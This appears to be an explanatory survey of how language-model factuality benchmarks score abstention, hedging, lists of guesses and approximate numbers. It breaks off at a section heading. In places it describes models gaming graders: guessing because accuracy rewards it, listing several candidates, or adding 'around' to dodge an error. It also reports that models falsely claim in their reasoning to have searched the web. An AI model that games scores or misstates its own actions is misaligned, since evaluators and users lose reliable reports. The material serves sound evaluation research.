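# Scoring abstention and hedging in factuality benchmarks for language models

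## Why a factuality benchmark has to score "I don't know"

A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers put the questions to a language model and count how often it answers correctly. Developers use these counts to compare models and to choose between versions of their own, hoping to reduce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. A response such as "I don't know" is hard to score because it states nothing. A benchmark can treat it as a failure, a success or something in between, and that choice can change which of two models ranks higher.

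### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short questions, each with a reference answer. For example, the reference answer to "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" is Michio Sugeno. A human trainer wrote each question and its answer, a second trainer answered it independently, and the question was kept only if the two answers agreed. To keep the benchmark hard, trainers also dropped any question that four responses from OpenAI models all got right.

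The grader, a model or program, then labels each response. SimpleQA's grader is a version of ChatGPT with written instructions. It compares the response with the reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the labels. They estimate that about 3% of the questions have a fault, such as a second right answer, which makes the questions a larger source of noise than the grader. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a 1,000-question version to remove wrong labels and repeated questions and to balance the topics.

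The headline number comes last. It is the figure reported on leaderboards and in product announcements, and it is usually accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. For SimpleQA, however, Wei and colleagues describe an ideal model that answers as many questions as it can and skips those it is not confident about. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 *Nature* article by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, points out that developers often report plain accuracy on SimpleQA anyway. When a benchmark reports only accuracy, the grader's third label no longer affects the score, because a wrong answer and an unanswered question both count as "not correct".

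Benchmarks also differ in where the model is supposed to get its answers. SimpleQA tests memory: the model has no documents and no internet, only what it absorbed in training. Other benchmarks supply a document or let the model use a search engine. Google's FACTS suite has a separate part for each of these, plus one for questions about images, and Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, report very different scores across them. Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6% on the memory questions and 73.2% on the search questions, and GPT-5 mini got 16.0% and 67.9%. (The parts use different questions, so the gap is not a clean measure of how much search helps.)

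When a model answers from memory, "I don't know" means that it did not retain the fact. When it can search, the answer means that the search did not find the fact, and when it works from a document, that the document does not contain it. Search makes the first case rarer, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that preceded the *Nature* article, notes that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search gives no clear answer.

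### Why accuracy rewards guessing

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the preprint, gives the example of a model asked for a stranger's birthday. Guessing "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while admitting ignorance always earns zero, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses outscores one that abstains.

Kalai and colleagues state the general version as Observation 1. It covers any grader that gives one point for a correct response and zero for everything else, including abstentions, and it assumes that the model could give some correct response. Even if the model is very unsure which response that is, it must assign some probability to at least one candidate, so giving that candidate has an expected score above zero. Abstaining always scores zero, so it is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. The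 proof is trivial, as the preprint notes, but the result applies widely because it assumes so little. It fails where "I don't know" is itself the correct answer, and a few benchmarks contain such questions.

How much guessing raises a model's expected score depends on the benchmark's format. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four older benchmarks that long dominated leaderboards. MMLU and HellaSwag are multiple-choice, while HumanEval and GSM8K require the model to write a program or a solution. None of them gives points for declining to answer. On the multiple-choice tests, even a random guess raises the expected score, since with four options it is right a quarter of the time. On the written tests, a guess helps only if the model has some information about the answer.

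Developers compare scores when they choose training data, methods and the version to release, so a habit that raises the score tends to survive, even if the model is not trying to score well. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on SimpleQA with four leading models. The model answers each question twice, checks whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. Wrong answers fell for all four models, but so did accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4 and from 37% to 34% for Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy fell because some of the withheld answers would have been right, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

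That is good evidence about the incentive. It is weaker evidence about what developers actually do, since nobody in the experiment was deciding whether to ship anything, and Kalai and colleagues picked the safeguard for its simplicity. Developers do sometimes accept the lower score. OpenAI itself released a model that abstains on about half of SimpleQA, and its post compares that model with an older one:

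| Response on SimpleQA | GPT-5-mini (thinking version) | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it also gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model answered, GPT-5-mini got about 46% right and o4-mini about 24%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would pick o4-mini, even though about three-quarters of its answers are wrong.

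The exact figures vary from run to run, but the order of the two models by accuracy has held up. When Kalai and colleagues repeated the test for the *Nature* article, GPT-5-mini was correct on 16.0% of questions and wrong on 20.8%, while o4-mini was correct on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. Cheng and colleagues report the same order on Google's memory questions, which come from a different company and a different pool, with o4-mini at 20.5% accuracy and GPT-5-mini at 16.0%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy does not seem to be due to a lack of knowledge, because it edged ahead of o4-mini once the prompt said that only correct answers would score.

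### How common this kind of grading is

One badly scored benchmark would matter little if the others gave credit for abstaining, but nine of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The ten came from four popular leaderboards, which they visited in June 2025. Two of these, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, were collections of existing tests. The other two each covered a single benchmark, SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert-level questions.

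The tenth, WildBench, uses real user conversations and has a grader model score each response out of ten, but it gives little credit for abstaining. An honest "I don't know" would probably get a 3 or 4, the scores for a response that does not help the user in a meaningful way. A "fair" response, which the instructions allow to contain factual errors and hallucinations, gets a 5 or 6. So a model may score higher on WildBench by making something up than by admitting that it doesn't know.

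Humanity's Last Exam comes closest to an exception among the other nine. Its main metric is accuracy, but it also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error does not measure hallucination, because a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

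The survey covers only ten benchmarks and is somewhat dated, since the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. Few of the ten are strictly factuality benchmarks; most test mathematics, programming, reasoning or instruction following. Specialist hallucination tests exist and could reward "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that these tests rarely make it onto the leaderboards developers care about, so a gain on one of them counts for little against losses on everything else. The survey supports this claim about what developers pay attention to only indirectly. It is stronger evidence of what popular tests reward, since nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know".

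### The opposite failure

If accuracy penalizes abstention too heavily, a benchmark can count only false statements instead. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines truthfulness this way. It has 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror or whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer is truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so "I have no comment" passes, even where the model could have produced the right answer under a different prompt. Lin and colleagues were this lenient because they saw no systematic way to decide what a model "really" knows, but they noted that a model that says "No comment" to all 817 questions would be perfectly truthful by this standard.

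Lin and colleagues therefore also scored informativeness, meaning whether an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. "I have no comment" scores the full 1.0 for truth but 0.1 for informativeness as an answer to the smashed mirror question. The two scores are independent, so a false answer can be informative. The instructions for human raters in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), which used TruthfulQA, give the example "They grow", which is false but counts as informative because it tries to answer the question. Lin and colleagues made one exception, for questions that nobody could answer. "No comment" gets full marks for both truth and informativeness as an answer to "Who won the 2032 Presidential Election?"

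The second score mattered a great deal. Lin and colleagues tested the largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, with its default prompt and with a "helpful" prompt that described a careful professor who replies "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Truthful answers rose from 20.4% to 58.1%, but answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. Almost all of the improvement came from true responses that contained little or no information. A prompt that framed the question as part of a blog post did better on the joint measure, at 24.0%.

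Scoring truthfulness alone also produced a strange ranking. The smallest model in the study, a 60-million-parameter version of the question-answering system UnifiedQA, gave truthful answers 58.0% of the time, level with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at its most careful. But only 8.0% of the UnifiedQA model's answers were both truthful and informative. The human participant gave truthful answers 94% of the time and answers that were both truthful and informative 87% of the time.

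The same reversal appears among newer models in SimpleQA's first results. Of the eight models that Wei and colleagues tested, Claude 3 Sonnet gave the fewest wrong answers, 19.3%, because it did not attempt 75.0% of the questions. It got only 5.7% right. GPT-4o got 60.8% wrong and 38.2% right. Claude 3 Sonnet therefore ranks first if only errors count, even though GPT-4o answered almost seven times as many questions correctly. Which of the two is more useful depends on how much damage a wrong answer does, which is why some benchmarks subtract points for errors. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer but, as Kalai and colleagues observe, don't specify how much better each is than the next.

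### Four kinds of response

The discussion so far has treated models as either answering or declining, but they can also hedge, leave out details or ask a question back. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues mentions these cases and calls its own division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a false trichotomy.

A question that SimpleQA excluded makes the differences easy to see. Wei and colleagues told their trainers not to ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right; the trainers had to write "which city" or "which company" instead. People outside a benchmark do not write so carefully. Here are four ways a model could respond to the loose version:

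| Kind of response | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Commits to one specific answer, with or without words of doubt | "They met in Chicago." |
| Conditional answer | Answers under a stated assumption, or gives one answer for each reading of the question | "If you mean the city, Chicago. If you mean the workplace, the law firm Sidley & Austin." |
| Abstention | Gives no answer, because the model lacks the knowledge or the question has no answer | "I don't know where they met." |
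| Omission | Leaves a relevant fact out of a longer answer without saying so | "They met through work, later married and have two daughters." |

"I think they met in Chicago" is still a direct answer, since it names one place and could be wrong. "I think" is a hedge, which can be added to almost any claim. An abstention also differs from a refusal on safety grounds, where the model may well know the answer but declines to give it. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark about the limits of what models know, counts abstentions and refusals separately for this reason.

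Omission is the easiest of the four to miss because it reads like a complete reply. If the reference answer were "Chicago", the last two examples in the table would both count as "not attempted" under SimpleQA's definitions, because neither gives or contradicts that answer. But only the abstention shows the reader that something is missing.

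## Direct answers: when a response counts as committed

Language models rarely reply with just a name or number. They express doubt, offer two names, round a figure, or give a year when the question asked for a date. The grader must then decide whether the model committed to an answer and, if so, which one. A wrong answer counts as an error if the model committed to it, and a response with no commitment counts as not attempted. This section starts with SimpleQA's grading prompt because several later benchmarks copied or adapted it.

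### The two checks behind SimpleQA's labels

In Wei and colleagues' scheme, the grader assigns one of three labels by checking whether a response contains the full reference answer and whether any part of it contradicts that answer. A response with the full answer and no contradiction is "correct". A response with a contradiction is "incorrect", even if it also contains the right answer. A response that lacks the full answer but doesn't contradict it is "not attempted".

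In one example, the question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect because it also credits van Dijk with a goal. The answer is still incorrect if the model adds that it only thinks van Dijk scored and is not totally sure.

Words of doubt therefore make no difference to the label. The grader's instructions show this with the question "What are the names of Barack Obama's children?" A response that most people would say Malia and Sasha, but that the model is not sure, is correct. A response that the child may be named James is incorrect. Both put an answer forward, and the grader judges that answer. (Whether the doubt tells the reader anything useful is a separate matter.)

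Here is how the original prompt and the revised one in SimpleQA Verified label some responses to this question, in shortened form:

| Response | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure | Correct | Correct |
| It may be that Obama's child is named James | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Malia, Sasha and Susan | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Malia | Incorrect | Incorrect |
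| One is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| Either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| I don't know | Not attempted | Not attempted |

A response that admits ignorance can also be graded incorrect. One of the examples admits to not knowing the children's exact names, then says that Obama has three children, and it is graded incorrect because the number is wrong. A nearly identical example that says "two children" is graded not attempted.

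The grader also judges only the final response, not the reasoning that many current models write out first. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), an evaluation of such models, found that the reasoning often showed clear uncertainty while the final answer showed none. Under SimpleQA's rules, such an answer still counts as committed.

### Listing several guesses

In the table, only the label for the list of alternatives changes. Wei and colleagues gave such a list as an example of an incorrect response, but their general rule allowed hedging and guessing as long as the response contained the full reference answer and nothing false. "Either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia" contains the full answer and, read as an either-or statement, is true. A grader could therefore mark it incorrect based on the example or correct based on the rule.

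If graders sometimes accept a list of candidate answers, a model can raise its score by guessing more than once. Suppose its top three candidates have a 40%, 30% and 20% chance of being right. Naming only the first succeeds 40% of the time, while a list of all three contains the right answer 90% of the time. The model has no more information when it gives the list, and the reader still can't tell which answer to use.

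Haas and colleagues closed this loophole in SimpleQA Verified by requiring the model to commit to one answer. A response may mention several candidates, but it must say which is most likely, and the grader judges only that one. If the response never settles on one, it counts as not attempted. In the example above, a list that ends in a choice is now correct 40% of the time, the same as if the model had given only its best guess, so listing more candidates no longer improves the score.

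The rule applies to alternatives, not additions. "Malia, Sasha and Susan" is still incorrect because it claims that all three are Obama's children.

Under a score that subtracts points for errors, the revision could let a model avoid a penalty by listing three wrong names and refusing to choose, even though naming any one of them would have been penalized. It is unclear whether the revised prompt allows this, because it also requires that nothing in a "not attempted" response contradict the reference answer, and a list of only wrong names arguably does. The revision also gives a useful shortlist, such as "it was one of these two", the same label as "I don't know", even though the shortlist tells the reader more.

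*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, grades lists the same way for a slightly different reason. In one example, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the reference answer is Carl Ginet. The model responds that it is not aware of who it was, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The response is graded as not attempted, and the stated reason is that the model admits ignorance, rather than that it fails to choose between the two names.

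The two reasons can lead to different grades for a response such as "I don't know, but my best guess is Carl Ginet." It commits to one name, so it counts as correct under Haas and colleagues' rule. A grader following Jackson and colleagues might stop at "I don't know" and mark it not attempted; their prompt has no example of this kind.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) settles that case with a prompt that requires any attempt, even a random guess, to be marked correct or incorrect. But the prompt also accepts any answer that "covers" the correct one. Read literally, that would let a list of guesses pass, a loophole Haas and colleagues had closed.

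### Vague and approximate numbers

Wei and colleagues told the grader to accept a numerical answer only if it is correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. In their example, the question is how many citations the Transformer paper has, and the reference answer is "120k". Answers of 115k and 124k are correct because they round to 120k, while 100k and 113k are incorrect.

"Around 100k" and "more than 50k" count as not attempted because they neither confirm nor contradict the reference answer. This is easy to accept for "more than 50k", which is true but fits a huge range of numbers. It is less obvious for "around 100k", since "100k" alone counts as incorrect. Adding "around" changes the grade to not attempted, whereas a wrong name is still incorrect with "I think" added.

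The reason for the difference is that "around" widens the range of numbers that would make a claim true, while "I think" does not change the claim. Still, a model could reduce its error count by putting "around" before every figure it is unsure of. Neither version of the prompt includes an example of the answer "around 120k" when 120k is correct.

Another weakness of the original rule was that the allowed error depended on how many digits the reference answer had. A reference answer of "120k" allows an error of about 4% in either direction, but 8,282, the number of UN Volunteers serving across the UN system in 2019, allows none. The original grader rejected an answer of 8,333, which is 0.6% too high. It also rejected a figure for visitors to Edinburgh Castle that was off by 46 people out of 2.1 million. One example in the original prompt contradicts this rule by accepting "1.75" for a height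 of 1.73 metres.

Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with a range written into each reference answer, and any number inside the range is correct. How wide the range is depends on the quantity:

| Kind of number | Allowed error | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small counts (up to 50) and inherently exact values | None | 89 |
| Medium quantities (about 51 to 10,000) | About 1% | 84 |
| Very large quantities (above 10,000) | About 5% | 12 |
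| Identifiers, codes and faulty entries | Excluded | 16 |

The range for the UN Volunteers question is 8,199 to 8,365, so 8,333 is now correct. In the revised citation example, the range is 118k to 122k, so 115k and 124k are no longer accepted. The change makes grading more consistent, but the range is occasionally too wide for the question's wording. The Edinburgh Castle question asks for the "exact number" of visitors, yet its range is more than 200,000 wide, and "2.1 million" would be correct.

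*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still used the old rule after the revision came out, so two papers can both report results with a "SimpleQA grader" yet treat the same number differently.

### True answers that are coarser than asked

A response can also be definite and true but less specific than the question requires. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, give the example of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, whose headquarters is at the Barbican Centre. "London" and "UK" are both true answers to the question of where the headquarters is, but a benchmark that accepts only "Barbican Centre" gives no credit for either.

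SimpleQA's written definitions would make "London" not attempted, because it neither contains nor contradicts the reference answer, but the label is less certain in practice. To check their data, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions. The grader marked 56 of the answers incorrect, including seven that were incomplete, such as a year where the question asked for a month and a year. Wei and colleagues also judged these seven wrong. That fits their example in which "Malia" alone is incorrect, but it doesn't fit their definition of "not attempted".

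Yona and colleagues propose grading against an ordered list of answers, from the most specific to the least. The grader finds the most specific answer on the list that the response matches. Any match counts as accurate, and a second score, informativeness, depends on the position of the match:

informativeness = exp(−λ(i − 1))

Here i is the position on the list, and λ sets how quickly the value falls for coarser answers. If λ is 0.5, "Barbican Centre" scores 1, "London" about 0.61 and "UK" about 0.37. A response that matches nothing scores 0, as does "I don't know".

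They applied this to 12,452 questions and two versions of Google's PaLM 2. With ordinary generation, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by only about 5 points, because the models tended to give specific answers even when those were wrong. ChatGPT did the same in another of their examples. When asked repeatedly when the economist Mark Bils was born, it gave March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. He was born on December 1, 1958, so each answer had the right year but the wrong month and day.

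So Yona and colleagues had the model answer several times and then report only what its answers had in common, which for Bils would be "1958". With methods of this kind, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. They also compared this with telling the model to say "I don't know" when it was unsure. For the medium-sized PaLM 2, both approaches cut wrong answers from 50% to between 35% and 37%. When told to admit ignorance, the model abstained on about 20% of questions and gave a coarse correct answer on about 5%. When it pooled its answers, those figures were about 7% and 20%, so it had partial knowledge on many of the questions where it would otherwise have abstained. PaLM 2 dates from 2023, so the size of the effect may well differ for current models.

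Coarse answers are easier to guess than specific ones, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a Russian-sounding name is enough to suggest "Russia" as a birthplace. When they checked a sample of their reference answers by hand, they also found that about 6% were uninformative, such as "a music label" in reply to a question about which music label represents a singer. These are good reasons to give a coarse answer less credit than a specific one, and to give none when anyone could have produced it from the question alone.

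Jackson and colleagues use a fourth label, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but not at the right level of detail. If the energy content of a fuel is 24.8 and the question asks for one decimal place, "25" is partially correct. Such an answer adds nothing to their headline score, so it scores the same as an abstention. Software versions and other identifiers must match exactly, so "1.5" is incorrect when the reference answer is "1.5.0".

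The boundary is hard to apply even in the prompt's own examples, which treat two similar answers differently without an obvious reason. When the reference answer is 28 million dollars, "28.1 million" is only partially correct because it gives more detail than necessary, but when the reference answer is "100 million", "100.2 million" is fully correct. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses a version of the same four-label prompt.

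### Responses that split the grader

To find out which responses the original rules handled badly, Haas and colleagues collected answers from several models and had the grader label each answer ten times. They set the grader's temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to the high value of 2.0, so that any uncertainty about a label would show up as disagreement among the ten. They then read the answers with the most disagreement and found four recurring patterns:

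| Pattern | Example | What the gradings disagreed on |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer with extra information or a correction | Names the right governor of Assam, then adds that he served for longer than the question implies | Correct or incorrect |
| An approximate number | Says an astronomer could classify 180 stars per hour; the reference answer is 200 | Correct or incorrect |
| A claim that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find | Could not find a Colombian footballer named Juan Guzmán in the major databases | Attempted or not |
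| A soft refusal, hedge or pushback | Says the show *Severance* never gives the exact number of years a character worked in his department; the reference answer is 7 | Attempted or not |

This method finds unstable labels but not cases where the grader makes the same mistake all ten times. Haas and colleagues do not report how common each pattern was.

Under the revised prompt, the grader should consider only the part of a correction that answers the question and ignore the rest unless it contradicts the reference answer. The response about Assam is correct because it gives the right name. A new example that first recommends using Obama's full name and then names both daughters is also correct. A correction that replaces the answer still counts as a commitment, so "Barack Obama does not have any children" is incorrect under both versions of the prompt.

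SimpleQA's grader judges only the answer to the question and ignores the rest of the response. This makes the labels more consistent, but a response marked correct can still contain false statements. For example, one response that the grader prompt labels correct names Barack Obama's daughters and adds their dates of birth, which the grader can't check because the reference answer contains only their names.

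Claims that the information is missing are harder to grade. Haas and colleagues added examples such as "I cannot find any information about the number of Barack Obama's children", which they label "not attempted". That label is reasonable for a statement about what the model found, but the *Severance* response makes a claim about the show. If the reference answer is right and comes from the show, that claim is false, and a reader who believes it will stop looking for the answer. The revised prompt still steers the grader towards "not attempted", because the response doesn't contradict the number 7.

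Another problem with the response about Juan Guzmán is that it mentions databases the model has access to, although SimpleQA Verified is meant to be run without tools. *FlagEval Findings Report* notes that many leading models claim in their reasoning to have searched the web when they could not. The "not attempted" grade does not capture an invented search or a false claim about a television show.

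The grade for a partial answer depends on whether the response indicates that something is missing. If the question asks for the names of Obama's children, "Malia" is incorrect, while "one is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other" is not attempted, probably because "Malia" alone implies that he has only one child. This distinction makes sense if the label is supposed to reflect what a reader would believe after reading the answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses a different rule for questions with several right answers. Its grader accepts an incomplete list as long as every item on it is right, so "Malia" would pass.

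### How often graders agree with people

The grader did well when Wei and colleagues read 300 responses by hand. In their test with the third trainer, 15 of the 56 answers that the grader marked incorrect were in fact right. That share is more than a quarter mainly because the trainer made few mistakes. If the grader's other labels are accurate, the trainer gave 959 right answers, and the grader rejected 1.6% of them. At the same rate, a model that gets half the questions wrong would have only about 8 right answers marked incorrect per 1,000 questions, in addition to roughly 500 real errors.

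More formal comparisons mostly support the graders on short answers. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people independently labelled 400 short answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had already graded. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.97 between Gemini and one person, 0.93 between Gemini and the other, and 0.95 between the two people. Gemini showed no sign of favouring its own answers. *Why Don't You Know?* reports 98.0% agreement between its grader and one human annotator on questions with a single answer.

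Agreement was lower in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tested models on questions about legislation. The grader and the human raters gave the same label to 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. Nearly all the disagreements ran in one direction:

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

Human raters marked 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers correct, but the grader marked only 62.1% correct. The grader tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough, while the raters accepted them. So how a grader treats coarse answers can change a model's score by several points, even when it agrees with human raters on most answers.

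The legal study and the study of 400 answers both used only two labels, correct and incorrect, so their agreement figures don't cover the distinction between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which is hard to apply to soft refusals and claims of missing information. Wei and colleagues included 100 "not attempted" responses in their reading, but they describe it as informal. Haas and colleagues give no agreement figure for their revised prompt, and Jackson and colleagues say only that their chosen grader matched human grading better than three alternatives did.

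Some benchmarks try to reduce errors from uncertain grading. For the memory questions in Google's FACTS suite, Cheng and colleagues added an "unknown" label for when the grader cannot determine whether a response matches the reference answer. They also have Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each response three times and average the results. When they used a panel of three different models instead, the ranking of the tested models stayed the same. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) more crudely counts every grader failure as "not attempted", so the model appears to have abstained when the grader failed.

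*AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, uses no grader model. The model being tested fills in a form with named fields or explicitly declines. A program then marks the response correct if every field matches the reference answer, declined if the model declined, and a "confident error" otherwise. This leaves no lists of guesses or soft refusals to interpret. The drawbacks are that 85 of the 228 fields are yes-or-no questions, which a coin flip gets right half the time, and that exact matching rejects some right answers. On the 24 questions with free-text fields, 20 of the 458 answers marked wrong would have been marked correct if the program had been more lenient about wording.

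## Hedges that inform and hedges that evade

SimpleQA's grader gives "Chicago" and "I think it was Chicago" the same label, but a reader might look up the second answer before relying on it. That extra work is worthwhile only if answers with "I think" are wrong more often than answers without it.

A benchmark can test whether a model's hedges are informative by comparing how often its hedged and unhedged claims are wrong, which doesn't require judging tone. Hedges are informative if the hedged claims are wrong more often, and more so the larger the difference. A hedge is evasive if it avoids commitment, as "around 100k" can, or if the model hedges everything, so that the reader can't tell which claims to trust.

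Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right:

| | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, stated plainly | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Model A, "I am unsure, but my guess is" | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Model B, the same hedge on every answer | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Three-way grading gives both models 60 correct and 40 incorrect. But a reader with time to check 50 answers would catch 35 of Model A's 40 errors by checking the hedged ones. With Model B, the reader would have to pick 50 at random and would catch about 20.

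Counting hedges doesn't distinguish those that inform from those that evade. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes a test in which a program counts hedging words to find contested topics where a model uses none in more than 33% of its responses. The test can expose overconfidence, but a model that hedges evasively in every response would pass. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that earlier work on detecting hedges did not separate "performed hesitancy" from genuine expressions of uncertainty.

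The gap in error rates can also mislead if hedges are rare. A model that hedged only two answers, both wrong, would have a 100% error rate on hedged claims, yet its other 38 errors would carry no warning. A common measure called AUROC takes both things into account. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less sure than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that the wording tells the reader nothing, and 1 means that it separates right from wrong perfectly. For a model that either hedges or doesn't, the formula is:

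AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged)

Model A hedges 87.5% of its wrong answers and 25% of its right ones, so its AUROC is 0.81. Model B's is 0.5, and the model with only two hedges scores 0.53.

### Scoring a stated probability

AUROC depends only on which answers sound surer than others, while the Brier score also depends on how sure they sound. Glenn Brier proposed the score for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better.

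Suppose that Model A hedges half of its answers, and that its plain answers mean "90% likely" and its hedged ones "30% likely". If these probabilities are accurate, a plain answer has a squared error of 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, which averages 0.09. The hedged answers average 0.21, so Model A scores 0.15 overall (lower is better). If Model B hedges every answer and its hedge means "60% likely", it scores 0.24.

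Model A's score would worsen from 0.15 to 0.33 if it attached its 30% hedge to all 100 answers, because the hedge would then also apply to 45 correct answers that it had given without one.

The squaring matters because it makes honesty the best policy. If a model has a probability p of being right and states a confidence c, its expected penalty is:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

The expected squared penalty is smallest when the stated confidence, c, equals the probability of being right, p. Statisticians call a scoring rule like this proper, because nobody can expect a better score by misstating their belief. Without the squaring, the score would reward exaggeration. A model with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.48 if it gave its confidence as 60%, but only 0.40 if it gave 100%.

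Changing the rewards can break this property. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, built a system that answers from a document and from the model's own memory, and it attaches a confidence to each remembered fact. They used a version of the Brier score in which true and false facts carry different weights. The best confidence to state then follows from:

odds of c = odds of p × (weight on true facts ÷ weight on false facts)

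If a fact has a 50% chance of being true, the system should state it with two-thirds confidence when the weights for true and false are 2 and 1, and with 20% confidence when they are 0.25 and 1. Pham Van and Tran wanted this because it makes the system state useful facts more strongly than peripheral ones. In a factuality benchmark, it would distort the model's stated confidence. If false claims weighed three times as much as true ones, a model that was 75% sure would score best by saying it was 50% sure.

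The Brier score is proper, but it partly measures accuracy. A model that was right 95% of the time and always gave 95% confidence would score 0.05, far better than Model A, even though its confidence would not help the reader identify which answers to doubt. Like calibration error, the Brier score also gives a perfect score to a model that gets every answer wrong with 0% confidence, so a benchmark has to report accuracy too.

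Calibration error is even less useful for finding evasive hedges. Model B assigns 60% confidence to each of its 100 answers and is right 60% of the time, so its calibration error is zero, the same as Model A's. A reader can learn from this hedge how reliable the model is overall, but not which answers to check.

### Turning words into probabilities

Models rarely give a probability such as "30%" unless asked. They usually write "I believe" or "possibly", which a benchmark has to convert into a number to compute a Brier score. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* gives the example "I believe the answer is apple", which could reasonably mean 30% to one reader and 70% to another. If Model A's hedge were that ambiguous, reading it as 70% would raise its Brier score from 0.15 to 0.23, almost level with Model B, even though its answers and wording were the same.

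One solution is a fixed table that assigns a probability range to each hedging phrase. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses one based on research into how people interpret such phrases. In its table, "somewhat doubtful" covers 30% to 40%, "possible" 40% to 55%, "likely" 55% to 70% and "very likely" 80% to 90%. A table like this is easy to apply, but it omits most of the hedges models write, such as "if memory serves".

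*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* instead asked people to rate whole sentences. Four models expressed answers at several levels of confidence, and five paid workers scored each of 10,000 sentences from 0 to 100. A small model trained to predict these scores had a typical error of about 7 points, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 using a prompt from earlier work.

Those figures probably understate how much readers disagree, because the researchers removed any score that fell too far from the average for that level of confidence. They kept only 12,762 of the 50,000 scores. Some workers had clearly been careless, for example by scoring an outright refusal as 100% confident. But the filter would also remove scores from a careful worker who understood "I believe" differently.

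*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* treats each hedge as a spread of probabilities, which preserves readers' disagreement about how confident it sounds. Two phrases might both average 70%, even though readers agree closely on one and disagree widely on the other. The penalty is largest when a wrong answer sounds confident to every reader. In one test, such answers received an average penalty of 2.93, compared with 0.49 for wrong answers that divided the readers, though the divisive answers also sounded somewhat less confident on average. Three small language models served as the readers in this test, and the researchers also compared their ratings with human ones.

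### How informative models' hedges are

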